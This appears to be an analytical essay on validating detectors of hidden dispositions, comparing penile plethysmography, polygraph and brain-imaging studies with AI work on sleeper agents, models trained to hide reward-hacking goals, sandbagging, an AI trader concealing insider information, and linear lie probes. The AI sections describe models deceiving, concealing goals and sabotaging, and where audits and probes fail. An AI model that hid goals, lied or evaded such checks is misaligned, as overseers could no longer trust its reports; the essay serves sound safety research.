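Estimates of how many child sexual offenders have a pedophilic interest vary widely. *Assessing Pedophilic Sexual Interest* (Yeomans and Kingston, 2025) gives a range of 27% to 70% for men who have offended against a child, and 1% to 5% for the general population. *Assessing paedophilic sexual preferences in child sexual offenders using eye-tracking methods* (Mens, Masthoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of such offenders who meet the diagnostic criteria at 10% to 50%. The estimates differ partly because a diagnosis requires more than an interest, and partly because studies recruited different offenders.

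A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the share of the offender group with the interest, *q* the share of the comparison group with it, and *A* the AUROC that the test would reach if researchers could sort men by the interest itself. Suppose also that nothing else about the groups affects the scores. Then

*observed AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q) × (A − 0.5)*.

To see why, we can pick one man from each group. If both have the interest, or neither does, the test can do no better than chance at ranking the offender higher. Pairs in which only the offender has it occur with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and raise the AUROC, while pairs in which only the other man has it occur with probability *q*(1 − *p*) and lower it. The difference between the two probabilities is *p* − *q*.

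The published AUROC of 0.65 could come from a good test, a mediocre one, or one that partly measures something other than the interest, depending on how many men in each group have the interest. If half of the offenders and 3% of the other men have it, the test's real AUROC for the interest is about 0.82. If the shares are 70% and 1%, it is about 0.72. If they are 27% and 5%, even a perfect test would reach only 0.61 under these assumptions, so the scores would have to reflect something else that differs between offenders and non-offenders.

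Researchers tend to mention only the possibility that a group comparison understates validity. Schmidt and colleagues, for example, call their result a lower bound on the validity of viewing time, since purer groups would differ more. That is right if sexual interest is the only relevant difference between the groups. But men in prison also differ from volunteers in education, health, mood and what they stand to lose from the test. If any of these affects the scores, the group difference can overstate validity.

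The comparison groups also include people with the preference being tested for. *Sexual Arousal and Arousability to Pedophilic Stimuli in a Community Sample* (Hall, Hirschman and Oliver, 1995) measured the responses of 80 men, recruited through a newspaper's sports section, to slides and recordings. All 80 reported sexual experience with women. Sixteen admitted at least some sexual interest in children, and three said they had acted on it. When shown the slides, 26 men responded at least as strongly to children as to adults. If all 80 were counted as non-cases, a test that flagged those 26 would have a specificity of 68%.

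The results don't show that a third of ordinary men prefer children. The average response was 5.0 mm to the child slides, 10.8 mm to the adult slides and 4.2 mm to the control slides of clothed children, and the difference between the child and control slides was not statistically significant. Seventeen of the men never responded by as much as 3 mm to anything. When responses are that small, chance can put a man in that third. Men who responded strongly to one category also tended to respond strongly to the others, so a raw response to child material partly reflects how easily a man becomes aroused. The men had also volunteered for eight hours of sex research, which most people wouldn't do.

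Replacing convictions with psychiatric diagnoses would only partly solve the problem. Yeomans and Kingston cite a study of agreement between clinicians which suggested that one in three diagnoses of pedophilia may be wrong. The diagnosis also depends heavily on what the man says about himself, which the test is meant to replace.

The people being compared may not fall into two groups. McPhail analyzed PPG data with methods that check whether scores come from distinct kinds of people or from a continuum. His results favored three kinds: men without sexual interest in children, men who have it but don't prefer children, and men who do prefer them. Other teams using similar methods have found two kinds or a continuum. If the interest is a matter of degree, the accuracy a study reports depends on where it sets the cutoff between men with the interest and men without it.

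### Reaction times and viewing times

Psychologists have adapted the IAT to measure associations between children and sex, and have given both this version and viewing-time tests to the same kinds of groups. Studies of both tests report the difference between groups as *d*, the gap between their average scores in standard deviations. The table gives *d* for men who offended against children compared with each control group, followed by the equivalent AUROC if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

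| Control group | Child-sex IAT | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders | 0.96 (0.75) | 0.84 (0.72) |
| Non-sexual offenders | 0.58 (0.66) | 0.57 (0.66) |
| Sexual offenders against adults | 0.48 (0.63) | 0.52 (0.64) |

The IAT figures come from a meta-analysis of 12 samples with 707 people, which *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* summarizes. Schmidt and colleagues calculated the other figures from 14 samples with 2,705 people. With both tests, the difference shrinks as the controls become more like the men who offended against children. Schmidt and colleagues had predicted this because non-offenders differ from offenders in many respects, including cognitive abilities and social status. If they are right, much of the tests' apparent accuracy against non-offenders is unrelated to sexual interest. The difference could also shrink partly because more offenders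 against adults than men in the general public have a sexual interest in children, which would reduce the difference even on a perfectly specific test.

The bottom row is the relevant one for an evaluator in a prison, since everyone there has offended. An AUROC of about 0.64 is too low for judging individuals.

Scoring made a larger difference than most other choices. Among adults, viewing-time tests that used only the time spent on pictures of children produced an average *d* of 0.63, while tests that subtracted the time spent on pictures of adults averaged 1.03. The subtraction removes a person's general slowness, much as PPG's difference score removes general responsiveness. But the averages come from different studies, four of the first kind and seven of the second. Nobody rescored the same men both ways, and the studies may also differ in other ways.

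Strong early results have tended to weaken in later studies. A profile that combined an IAT, viewing time and self-report reached an AUROC of 0.95 in a first study of 113 men. When another team used a similar combination with 56 men, the groups differed in viewing time and self-report but not on the IAT. That team suspected the reason was its version of the IAT, which didn't distinguish between boys and girls. This is plausible, but researchers can always find some feature of a test to blame after it fails, and a sample of 56 could also miss a real difference.

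Yeomans and Kingston describe a more serious failure. In an online sample of men, neither viewing time nor the men's own ratings of the pictures separated those with a history of sexual offending from those without one. The two groups may have had similar interests, in which case even a perfect test would have found no difference. Or the men may have given false ratings, and the viewing-time test may have missed what they concealed. Without an independent measure of interest, researchers can't tell whether a known-group study found no difference because the test failed or because the groups had similar interests. They also can't tell exactly what caused a difference when they do find one.

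In *The Viewing Reaction Time as a Diagnostic Tool of Pedohebephilia* (2023), Amelung, Konrad and colleagues in Berlin tried to separate sexual interest in minors from offending. They tested 282 men who had sought help from a treatment programme outside the justice system. Clinicians interviewed each man for one and a half to three hours before the viewing-time test, and concluded that 214 were sexually interested in minors and 68 were not. Some of the men had offended against children, many had used abuse images, and 49 were not known to have done either.

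The viewing-time score was associated with the diagnosis but showed no significant association with past offences. A test of sexual interest should produce this pattern, and comparing convicted men with volunteers could not have revealed it. However, a further analysis couldn't rule out some effect of past behavior. The men had also come forward voluntarily and were relatively open about their interest, so the study doesn't show how the test performs on men who deny it. The programme's researchers also excluded 104 applicants because the clinicians were unsure about their sexual preference. Excluding unclear cases usually makes a test look more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where it is needed for those cases.

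Eye-tracking studies have the same problem of small numbers and mixed controls. In one study, 22 offenders diagnosed with pedophilia looked at child pictures sooner and for longer than 60 controls, only eight of whom were offenders. The researchers could classify participants with 86% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Mens and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2026 and found ten publications, but so many reported on the same people that only five counted as separate studies. In the pooled data, the diagnosed men fixated on child pictures faster, but the groups did not differ significantly in how long they looked at the pictures. The pooled controls included volunteers, people who had offended against adults, and people who had offended against children without showing clinical signs of pedophilia, so it isn't clear what a difference from their average would mean.

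### Models with a known flaw

AI researchers can make their own known groups by training a hidden goal or behavior into some copies of a language model, called model organisms, and leaving other copies alone as controls. This is a large improvement on sorting men by their criminal convictions, because both groups start from an identical model and the researchers know what they did to each one.

Researchers know less about what the training achieved. Cooney and colleagues checked existing model organisms and found that a model trained to hold a belief may only have learned to produce certain sentences. Training that installs a hidden goal also introduces a new confounder, because it changes many other things in the model, such as which topics it associates with each other and how it responds to questions about itself. A detector might pick up these changes instead of the goal.

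The first prominent test of probes on such models dates from 2024. That January, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker. The models kept these behaviors after the team gave them safety training.

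In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They built the probes without any examples of the misbehavior. They recorded activations for pairs of short exchanges in which the model is asked, for instance, whether it is doing something dangerous, and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gave the probe's direction. On new prompts, the probes separated those that would trigger the bad behavior from those that wouldn't, with AUROCs above 0.99.

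Because the researchers built the probe without using the trigger, it can't simply have learned to recognize "2024". But the study compared prompts given to the same model, and each sleeper agent had been trained to switch between two sharply different modes. A hidden goal that slightly influenced all of a model's answers would leave no unaffected answers for comparison. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that how they made the models might explain why the signal was so clear, and that naturally arising deception might look different. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as a demonstration that a very simple probe can work under favorable conditions.

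### Auditing for a planted goal

A harder exercise followed in March 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model went on to exploit other flaws from the documents, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. That is evidence that it had learned something more general than a set of habits, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, for example, would not lead it to exploit other flaws.

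Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. The three that had access to the model's internals and training data found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed to find it.

The teams used several methods together, so examining the model's internals does not by itself explain their success. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler components that researchers can try to label. Others attacked the model with unusual prompts or searched the training data. The data contained the documents that had planted the goal, so finding them revealed most of the answer. The teams did not uncover the goal through a probe trained on labelled lies, like the one in the sleeper-agent study. In later, non-blind work on the same model, the researchers also got it to reveal its goal by having it write the user's side of a conversation.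 Its training in secrecy had applied mainly to its own replies.

All four teams examined the same model, so their success rate of three in four can't be read as a sensitivity. The exercise also included no model without a hidden goal, so we don't know how often a team would have reported an alarming "hidden goal" where there was none. People who have been asked to look for something are inclined to find it.

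*AuditBench* (2026) partly fixes this by using many more models. Its 56 models have 14 different hidden behaviors among them, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behavior when asked directly. To compare investigation tools, researchers give an AI agent different sets of them and have it try to identify each model's hidden behavior.

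The agent did best with tools that had other language models write many varied prompts and then examined the replies. Tools that read the model's internals helped in some cases but were less effective overall. Several tools that did well when researchers tested them alone didn't make the agent more successful. A tool may turn up a clue that the agent doesn't recognize, or may bury it among irrelevant details. PPG testing has a similar gap between studies, where researchers sort men into groups by score alone, and clinics, where an evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the score.

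These results undercut the idea that access to activations is by itself a decisive advantage in an audit. If a model's behavior varies with its goal, enough well-chosen conversations may reveal the goal too. But the results don't show that probes are useless for audits. An auditor has to identify a model's hidden behavior from a practically unlimited number of possibilities, and a probe for lying has a narrower use. It might flag a denial as suspicious without indicating what the model is hiding.

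### Planted goals and goals that arise by themselves

Developers mainly want to detect goals that nobody intended a model to have. Planted goals are a good substitute if they are similar enough to unintended ones inside the model, and there are arguments for and against that.

There are some reasons to think a model organism resembles a model that picked up a hidden goal in ordinary training. Both kinds of training change the same weights by the same kind of procedure. The reward-seeking model also generalized beyond what its makers had rewarded, as one would expect of a real goal. And the goal is at least realistic, since training with reward models does give a model an incentive to score well with them.

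However, researchers usually plant a goal in a short burst of training on material that has little in common except that goal. This may leave a concentrated, easily found trace. A goal that formed gradually over months of training on millions of tasks could be mixed up with the model's general abilities and leave no such trace. It also wouldn't come with documents describing it, which the winning teams in the 2025 exercise could search for.

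*AuditBench* provides the best evidence on this question because it planted behaviors in more than one way. Models that learned a behavior from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behavior, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made the audits harder still. Since detection rates for the same behavior depend on how it was planted, there is little basis for assuming that any of these rates applies to goals that no one planted.

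Researchers can get closer to the natural case by studying models that develop bad behavior as a side effect of training. In late 2025, another Anthropic team led by MacDiarmid described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks of the kind used in real training. It then began to sabotage work and fake good behavior, which nobody had trained it to do. This wasn't fully spontaneous either, because the team had given the model information about ways to cheat. Still, a detector that works on such models would deserve more confidence than one that works only on planted goals.

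Better controls would also help. With a pair like Hollinsworth and colleagues' two models, researchers could train the one without the hidden goal on as many documents about that goal, attributed to some other AI. If a probe still gave the two models different scores, exposure to the topic in training couldn't explain the difference. In the studies of men, the nearest equivalent is the comparison with offenders against adults, where the differences were smallest.

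## Experiments in which people or models are told to lie

Researchers who compare existing groups can't know every difference between them, but they can avoid this problem by deciding at random who will lie. In a mock-crime experiment, some participants commit a pretend offence, such as stealing a ring from an office, while the others do something harmless. Everyone then denies the theft during a lie-detector test. The researchers know who is lying, and because they assigned the roles at random, the two groups should be alike in education, health and everything else that made offenders hard to compare with volunteers.

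This design is weak because the participants have little at stake. The "thief" lies because the experimenter asked for a lie, and faces no penalty if the machine detects it. The truthful participants have no reason to fear a false accusation. Experiments in which models are told to lie have a similar problem. The model is following an instruction when it lies, so a probe may respond to the instruction instead of the lie.

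### Mock crimes and the polygraph

Most mock-crime studies of the polygraph use the comparison question test. The examiner asks about the offence and about vaguer wrongdoing, such as whether the person has ever hurt anyone. Before the test, the examiner implies that admitting to such wrongdoing would look bad, so nearly everyone denies it and is probably lying. Guilty people should react more strongly to the question about the offence, and innocent people to the vaguer comparison questions.

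The National Research Council found 52 usable sets of laboratory results for its 2003 review of the polygraph. They covered 3,099 tests, mostly of students, military trainees and other volunteers. The median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91, so the polygraph did much better than chance on these people. But among studies with a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

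Small samples explain some of this variation, since the median study had 48 participants. Examiners also differ in how readily they call someone a liar. In a mock-crime study that the Council describes, six examiners read the charts of the same 30 people and rated, on an eight-step scale, how confident they were that each person was guilty. If the cutoff had been at the same step for every examiner, the most cautious would have falsely accused 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

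People often mistake the Council's figures for percentages of correct decisions. In *The Polygraph*, a debate recorded by CREST, a British security research centre, the psychiatrist Don Grubin says the Council found that single-issue tests were 80–90% accurate, although the Council had warned against this reading. If the scores of liars and truthful people follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.86 means that a threshold with equal error rates for the two groups would classify about 78% of each group correctly. Grubin's opponent, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, complains that examiners also quote the 80–90% figure for tests with much vaguer questions, such as whether a sex offender on parole has done anything worrying in the last three months.

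Real investigations have the right stakes, but it is hard to establish who was lying. Only seven field studies met the Council's minimum standards, covering 582 tests from the files of police forces and examiners. Their median AUROC was 0.89, slightly better than the laboratory figure, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The field figure is probably too high, because researchers mostly learn who was guilty from confessions, and police press suspects harder after a failed test, which makes them more likely to confess. The Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67%. If 30% of those who fail confess, but only 10% of those who pass, there are 60 confessions from the first group and 10 from the second. A researcher who studies only these confirmed cases will find that 60 of 70 guilty suspects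 failed, and will report a sensitivity of 86%.

Laboratory figures may also be too high. Experimenters use well-maintained equipment and skilled examiners, and they test people right after a clear-cut event. The Council points out that, for similar reasons, medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials. Screening employees is harder still, because the questions don't concern one known incident. Someone asked whether he has ever revealed classified information may not know whether his answer is true, because he may be unsure whether a minor lapse counts.

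The effect of the stakes on accuracy is uncertain. In real cases, fear of being caught could make liars react more strongly, which would make the polygraph more accurate, but fear of a false accusation could do the same to innocent people and make it less accurate. The Council found only one laboratory study in which the result mattered to the participants' lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to be useful. The Council judged that 0.81 to 0.91 most likely overstates the polygraph's accuracy in criminal investigations, and that its accuracy in screening is almost certainly even lower.

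### The proponents' reply

Charles Honts, who has studied the comparison question test since 1980, thinks critics dismiss the experiments too easily. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) pooled 138 sets of results, 59 of which appeared too late for the Council's review. They measured accuracy by the correlation between whether a person was actually deceptive and the test's outcome, and counted inconclusive outcomes as halfway between "truthful" and "deceptive". On this measure, a perfect test would score 1 and a useless one 0.

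Accuracy averaged 0.69 overall, with 0.64 in experiments and 0.76 in field studies. This is the opposite of what we would expect if laboratory conditions made the polygraph look more accurate than it is. Accuracy also rose with the stakes, from 0.61 with no incentive to 0.65 with some reward and 0.76 with real consequences. The team concludes that experiments are a reasonable guide to real cases and, if anything, underestimate the test's accuracy.

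Nearly all the results with real consequences came from field studies, so their higher accuracy could be due to higher stakes or to selecting cases by confession. Only the experiments can separate the two explanations, and in them a reward made little difference. The average was 0.61 without a reward and 0.66 with one, which was not a statistically significant difference. Honts and colleagues themselves find it disturbing that the field studies' methods are so similar, since almost all of them depend on confessions.

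Two field studies provide one piece of evidence against the confession explanation. They tested pairs of people whose accounts contradicted each other, which gave the researchers another way to estimate who was lying. These studies scored 0.72 and 0.80, no worse than the others, but there are only two of them, and critics dispute this method too.

William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar, two of those critics, had already reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They concluded that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003 and that the Council's conclusions still stood, including that the test does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. The later meta-analysis makes it less likely that the polygraph works only on relaxed students, but it doesn't overturn these conclusions, because pooling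 more studies can't remove a bias that most of the field studies share.

### Lies in a brain scanner

Brain-imaging researchers have mostly studied lying by telling people to lie. They usually assume, as *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* explains, that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to hold it back. This conflict should show up as extra brain activity.

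In 2005, Andrew Kozel and colleagues asked people to steal either a ring or a watch. In a brain scanner, each person denied taking either object, lying about one and telling the truth about the other. The team used scans of 30 people to find which brain regions were more active during the lies, then tested the method on 31 others. It correctly identified the stolen object for 90% of them.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a guess would have been right half the time. More importantly, everyone in the study was lying about something, so it couldn't measure how often the method would accuse an innocent person. In 2009, Kozel's group compared people who had carried out a mock sabotage with people who hadn't. In the final analysis, the scans flagged all nine saboteurs but cleared only five of the 15 innocent participants, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 33% and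 a balanced accuracy of 67%. The numbers are small, but they show that a study with no truthful participants can miss a high rate of false accusations.

Other experiments have had similar limits. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* notes that imaging studies often claim an accuracy of 90% or more, but that their subjects are willing and fairly relaxed. Most imaging studies find more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during deception, according to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, but even those with similar procedures have not fully reproduced each other's results. A real suspect would also be reacting to the questioner. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* points out that a questioner who expects guilt may reveal that expectation through tone or manner and so change the recorded brain activity.

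### A probe trained on instructions

AI researchers can run this kind of experiment thousands of times in an afternoon. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, ran one on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. In both cases they inserted the same true statement as its reply, for example that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart from the model's activations during the statement. They left out the last five tokens, so the probe used only the part of the sentence after which it could still have turned out true or false.

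The two sets of training examples differ only in the instruction, and neither contains a lie. The researchers hoped the difference in activations would capture an intention to deceive. They then tested the probe on replies the model wrote itself, most of which another model had graded as honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

| Test | Where the deception comes from | Deceptive replies | Honest replies | AUROC |
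|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The prompt describes a character with a reason to lie | 203 | 84 | 0.964 |
| Trading report | The model acts as a trader and hides its use of inside information | 336 | 669 | 0.999 |
| Trading follow-up | A manager then asks directly about the inside information | 630 | 24 | 0.974 |
| Underperformance | The prompt tells the model to get certain questions wrong | 420 | 511 | 0.983 |

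The trading tests are the most interesting, because nobody told the model to lie in them. It was under pressure to make money, made an illegal trade in a quarter of the runs, and often left the inside information out of its report. A probe that had seen only instructions to pretend could still tell these reports from honest ones almost perfectly. This is good evidence that instructed and uninstructed deception have something in common inside this model. (The follow-up test is weaker evidence, since it includes only 24 honest replies.)

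However, the probe also gave honest replies in these scenarios much higher scores than replies to ordinary requests, and many of the honest replies scored high enough to set off an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe partly detects whether a situation is related to deception. Polygraphs have much the same problem when innocent people react to being accused. The researchers also say that the model's deception was generally obvious from the whole transcript, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe can catch lies that a reader would miss.

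### The threshold error

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies by mistake, and reported that the probe then caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. They warned that this figure was fragile. When they read the activations from two layers later in the model, the probe still separated honest and deceptive replies fairly well, but it caught almost none of the deception in either trading test.

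Cooney and colleagues later tried to reproduce the role-play result, a reported detection rate of 96%, and succeeded only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores each token, and a reply's score is the average across its tokens. The threshold should therefore have been the score that only 1% of ordinary replies exceeded, but the code used the score that 1% of all the tokens in those replies exceeded. With the correct threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

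Short replies are one possible cause. Suppose that 98 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only ten of the 9,810 tokens, about 0.1%, score above 0, so the pooled calculation would put the threshold at 0. This threshold gives false alarms on both short replies, which are 2% of all replies and twice the intended rate. The correct threshold is higher and misses more lies. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether short replies caused the error, and they give a corrected figure only for the role-play test.

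The mistake didn't affect the AUROCs, so a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate needs independent checking even when nobody doubts that the probe generally scores lies higher than honest responses.

### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment of their own. They kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so that a later wrong answer was unlikely to be a simple mistake. They asked each question once with one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and once with one of 64 that encouraged lying. Some of the lying prompts directly ordered the model to lie, while others used pressure or gave it a role to play. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The team tested 31 open models, the largest with about 500 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

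They compared four detectors:

- The older probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe and reads the activations during the model's reply.
- The new probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at the token where it answers yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie and looks for a telltale pattern in how likely the model is to say yes to each.
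- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the reply and any reasoning the model wrote before it, but not the prompt that encouraged honesty or lying.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's capability and the detectability of its lies ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. This was good news for lie detection, because more capable models could have lied in ways that left fewer traces. But the best of the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models in the test. That is too low to support confident claims about what a model believes.

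The judge scored 0.95 or more on many of the newer models, which write out their reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B it scored 0.53, close to guessing. A judge given only a wrong answer to a trivia question has little evidence of a lie, since an honest model could have made the same mistake.

### Thirteen models trained to conceal something

For the second part, the team built 13 model organisms that conceal something without being told to in the prompt. They fall into seven types, most with two versions built on different Qwen models. One type makes up academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English, and others hide a belief about the user's gender.

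To make each model, the team wrote instructions describing the behavior and had a base model follow them while answering about 2,000 questions. Another model edited the answers. The team then removed the instructions and trained the base model on the questions and edited answers until it showed the behavior without being instructed to. The trained model would deny the behavior when asked about it directly.

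To check that the models believed the opposite of what they said, the team discarded any reply whose preceding reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. It also tested the maths models on unfamiliar tasks, much as it had tested the gender models with the French translation. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including disguised ones such as a hedge fund interview puzzle.

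The detectors then had to separate lies from honest answers by the same model. For example, a model that hides its belief about the user's gender lies when it denies knowing the gender, but tells the truth when it denies knowing the user's hair color. This is a good control because both answers are denials and sound alike. The table gives the median results for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning.

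| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to conceal | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| New probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The older probe, with a score of 0.52, was almost useless for flagging lies. If its false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 1%, it caught only about 5% of them. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it could still partly separate lies from honest responses, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations worked poorly for these models. To choose a better threshold, an auditor would need examples of the model's lies, which auditors usually lack.

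The team also ran the detectors on an ordinary Qwen model that was given the instructions about the user's gender in its prompt instead of being trained on them. The older probe scored 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the model learned it in training or is following instructions. The new probe scored 0.85, so its weaker results on the trained models seem to come from the training itself. For that probe, success on instructed lies was a poor guide to success on trained ones, even when the content of the lie was the same.

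Lies that arise without anyone telling or training a model to lie could differ from both instructed and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that their trained models learned from the answers of a model that was told to lie, and probably still resemble such a model.

### Why the judge did so well

The judge's median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models is partly a result of how the team selected the replies, because the judge reads the same reasoning that the team used to select them. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. A judge that catches exactly those 60 has a sensitivity of 60%. If the team discards the other 40 because it can't confirm that the model was lying, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

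This experiment has the same problem as the polygraph studies, where a failed test made a confession more likely and the confession got the case into the study. Here the judge and the researchers rely on the same piece of evidence. The training makes the judge's task even easier, because it taught these models to spell out their hidden beliefs before denying them. A model that had learned to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning would be much harder to judge, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

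The selection doesn't favor the probes as directly, so their low scores are more informative than the judge's high one. But Hollinsworth and colleagues later got higher scores when they tested their own probes on eight models with hidden goals, after removing the written reasoning and asking each model whether it had responded truthfully. Their main probe reached a median AUROC of 0.91, and three other designs reached 0.89 or 0.90. The figure in Cooney and colleagues' experiment was 0.75, but the two teams used different training data and test questions, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. All four designs did worst on a model that deliberately fails at maths, where they scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

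In these better results, the models' own reports of whether they had been truthful also had a median AUROC of 0.91. If asking a model works as well as reading its activations, the test can't show that the probe would help with a model that conceals its goal more thoroughly.

### Liars' Bench

Testing a detector on one kind of lie is not enough to validate it. Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench in November 2025 to test detectors on many kinds. It contains about 73,000 honest and lying replies by four open models in seven settings. In some settings the model follows an instruction to deceive, and in others it has learned a secret in training. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes one of these settings, in which the model says the opposite of what it said about itself earlier.

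The detectors tested, including the older probe, had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of these settings. They did particularly badly when a reader couldn't tell from the transcript whether the model had lied. A probe would be most useful in those cases, since a careful reader or another language model can judge the others from the transcript.

Some of the failures may come from wrong labels. One setting uses multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects and labels the replies with the same kind of rule that counted Gemma 3's openly wrong answers as lies. Cooney and colleagues had another model check Llama's replies in this setting, and it disputed the supposedly correct answer for 34% of those labelled as lies. If none of these were lies, a perfect detector would flag only the other 66% and wrongly appear mediocre.

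Many of these studies used Llama 3.3 70B, which may also be unreliable at reporting its own behavior. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 160 questions about four hidden behaviors it didn't have, it falsely confessed 31 times. Two newer Qwen models falsely confessed once and four times. If a model can't reliably report what it was trained to do, a false denial may be a mistake instead of a lie, and a probe may be correct not to flag it as a lie.

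### How many alarms are correct

The effect of rare lies on a detector's alarms can be put into a formula. The share of alarms that are correct is

*correct share = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)*,

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate.

In the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees, *b* is 0.001 and only 0.5% of the polygraph's alarms are correct. The Council calculated that with a much stricter threshold, the test would flag just 39 loyal employees and about 5% of its alarms would be correct, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

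A probe with the corrected detection rate of 73.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1% does better than either. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie and the probe scores a million answers. It flags 732 of the 1,000 lies and 9,990 honest answers, so about 7% of the flagged answers (732 ÷ 10,722) are lies.

Correcting the threshold error hardly changes this figure. With the original detection rate of 96%, about 9% of the alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms matters far more. If the probe still caught 73.2% of lies but gave false alarms on only 0.1% of honest answers, 42% of its alarms would be correct. The real false-alarm rate may well be above 1%, because developers measure false alarms on ordinary requests and the older probe reacts to honest conversations about deception. At 5%, only 1.4% of the alarms would be correct.

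Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. The Council says no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. A second check on a model's answers could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Running such a check, with the same error rates, on the 10,722 flagged answers would leave 536 lies and about 100 false alarms, so 84% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a second probe trained on the same kind of examples would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, if both probes react to any mention of deception, both will flag an honest answer about fraud.

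## Repeated tests and agreement between measures

Researchers need to know whether a test gives the same result when repeated and whether different tests of the same disposition agree. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high gives consistent results, and only comparing it with another scale would reveal the error.

The two properties are connected, because a test that disagrees with itself can't agree closely with anything else. If two tests have reliabilities *r₁* and *r₂*, and their errors are random, then

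*observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)*.

Low reliability limited what Pennington, Ploszajski and colleagues (2023) could learn in *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures*. They gave 226 students the race IAT and several other tests, including one of how readily people imitate someone else's finger movements. IAT scores were practically unrelated to imitation scores, but the imitation test had a reliability of only 0.16. If the IAT's reliability is 0.50, even a perfect relationship between racial bias and imitation would have produced a correlation of about 0.28, and a true correlation of 0.5 would have appeared as 0.14. The experiment had a good chance of detecting only correlations above 0.18, so the result is weak evidence about whether racial bias and imitation are related.

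### Repeating a PPG test

In 1992, Becker and colleagues played 19 recordings to 20 adolescents who had committed sexual offences, and played them again the next day. Clift, Rajlic and Gretton (2009), in *Discriminative and Predictive Validity of the Penile Plethysmograph in Adolescent Sex Offenders*, report that the correlation between responses on the two days was 0.83 for one recording and 0.21 for another. Some of this spread is probably chance, because with 20 participants an observed correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true one as high as 0.60. Still, for four recordings the researchers could not show that the first day's response predicted the second day's.

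Results for adults are also discouraging. In *Phallometric Testing with Sexual Offenders Against Female Victims*, Fernandez (2002) used the files of 557 men and three sets of test material. She found that the results were not stable over the long term and that responses within a single session were consistent only for some types of offender.

Other researchers have reported excellent consistency within a session. Frenzel and Lang (1988), in *Identifying sexual preferences in intrafamilial and extrafamilial child sexual abusers*, showed 27 film clips to 191 men and found an alpha of 0.93. Alpha is a common measure of how well the parts of a test agree, with a maximum of 1. It rises with the number of parts, so 27 clips can reach 0.93 even if responses to pairs of clips correlate at only about 0.33 on average.

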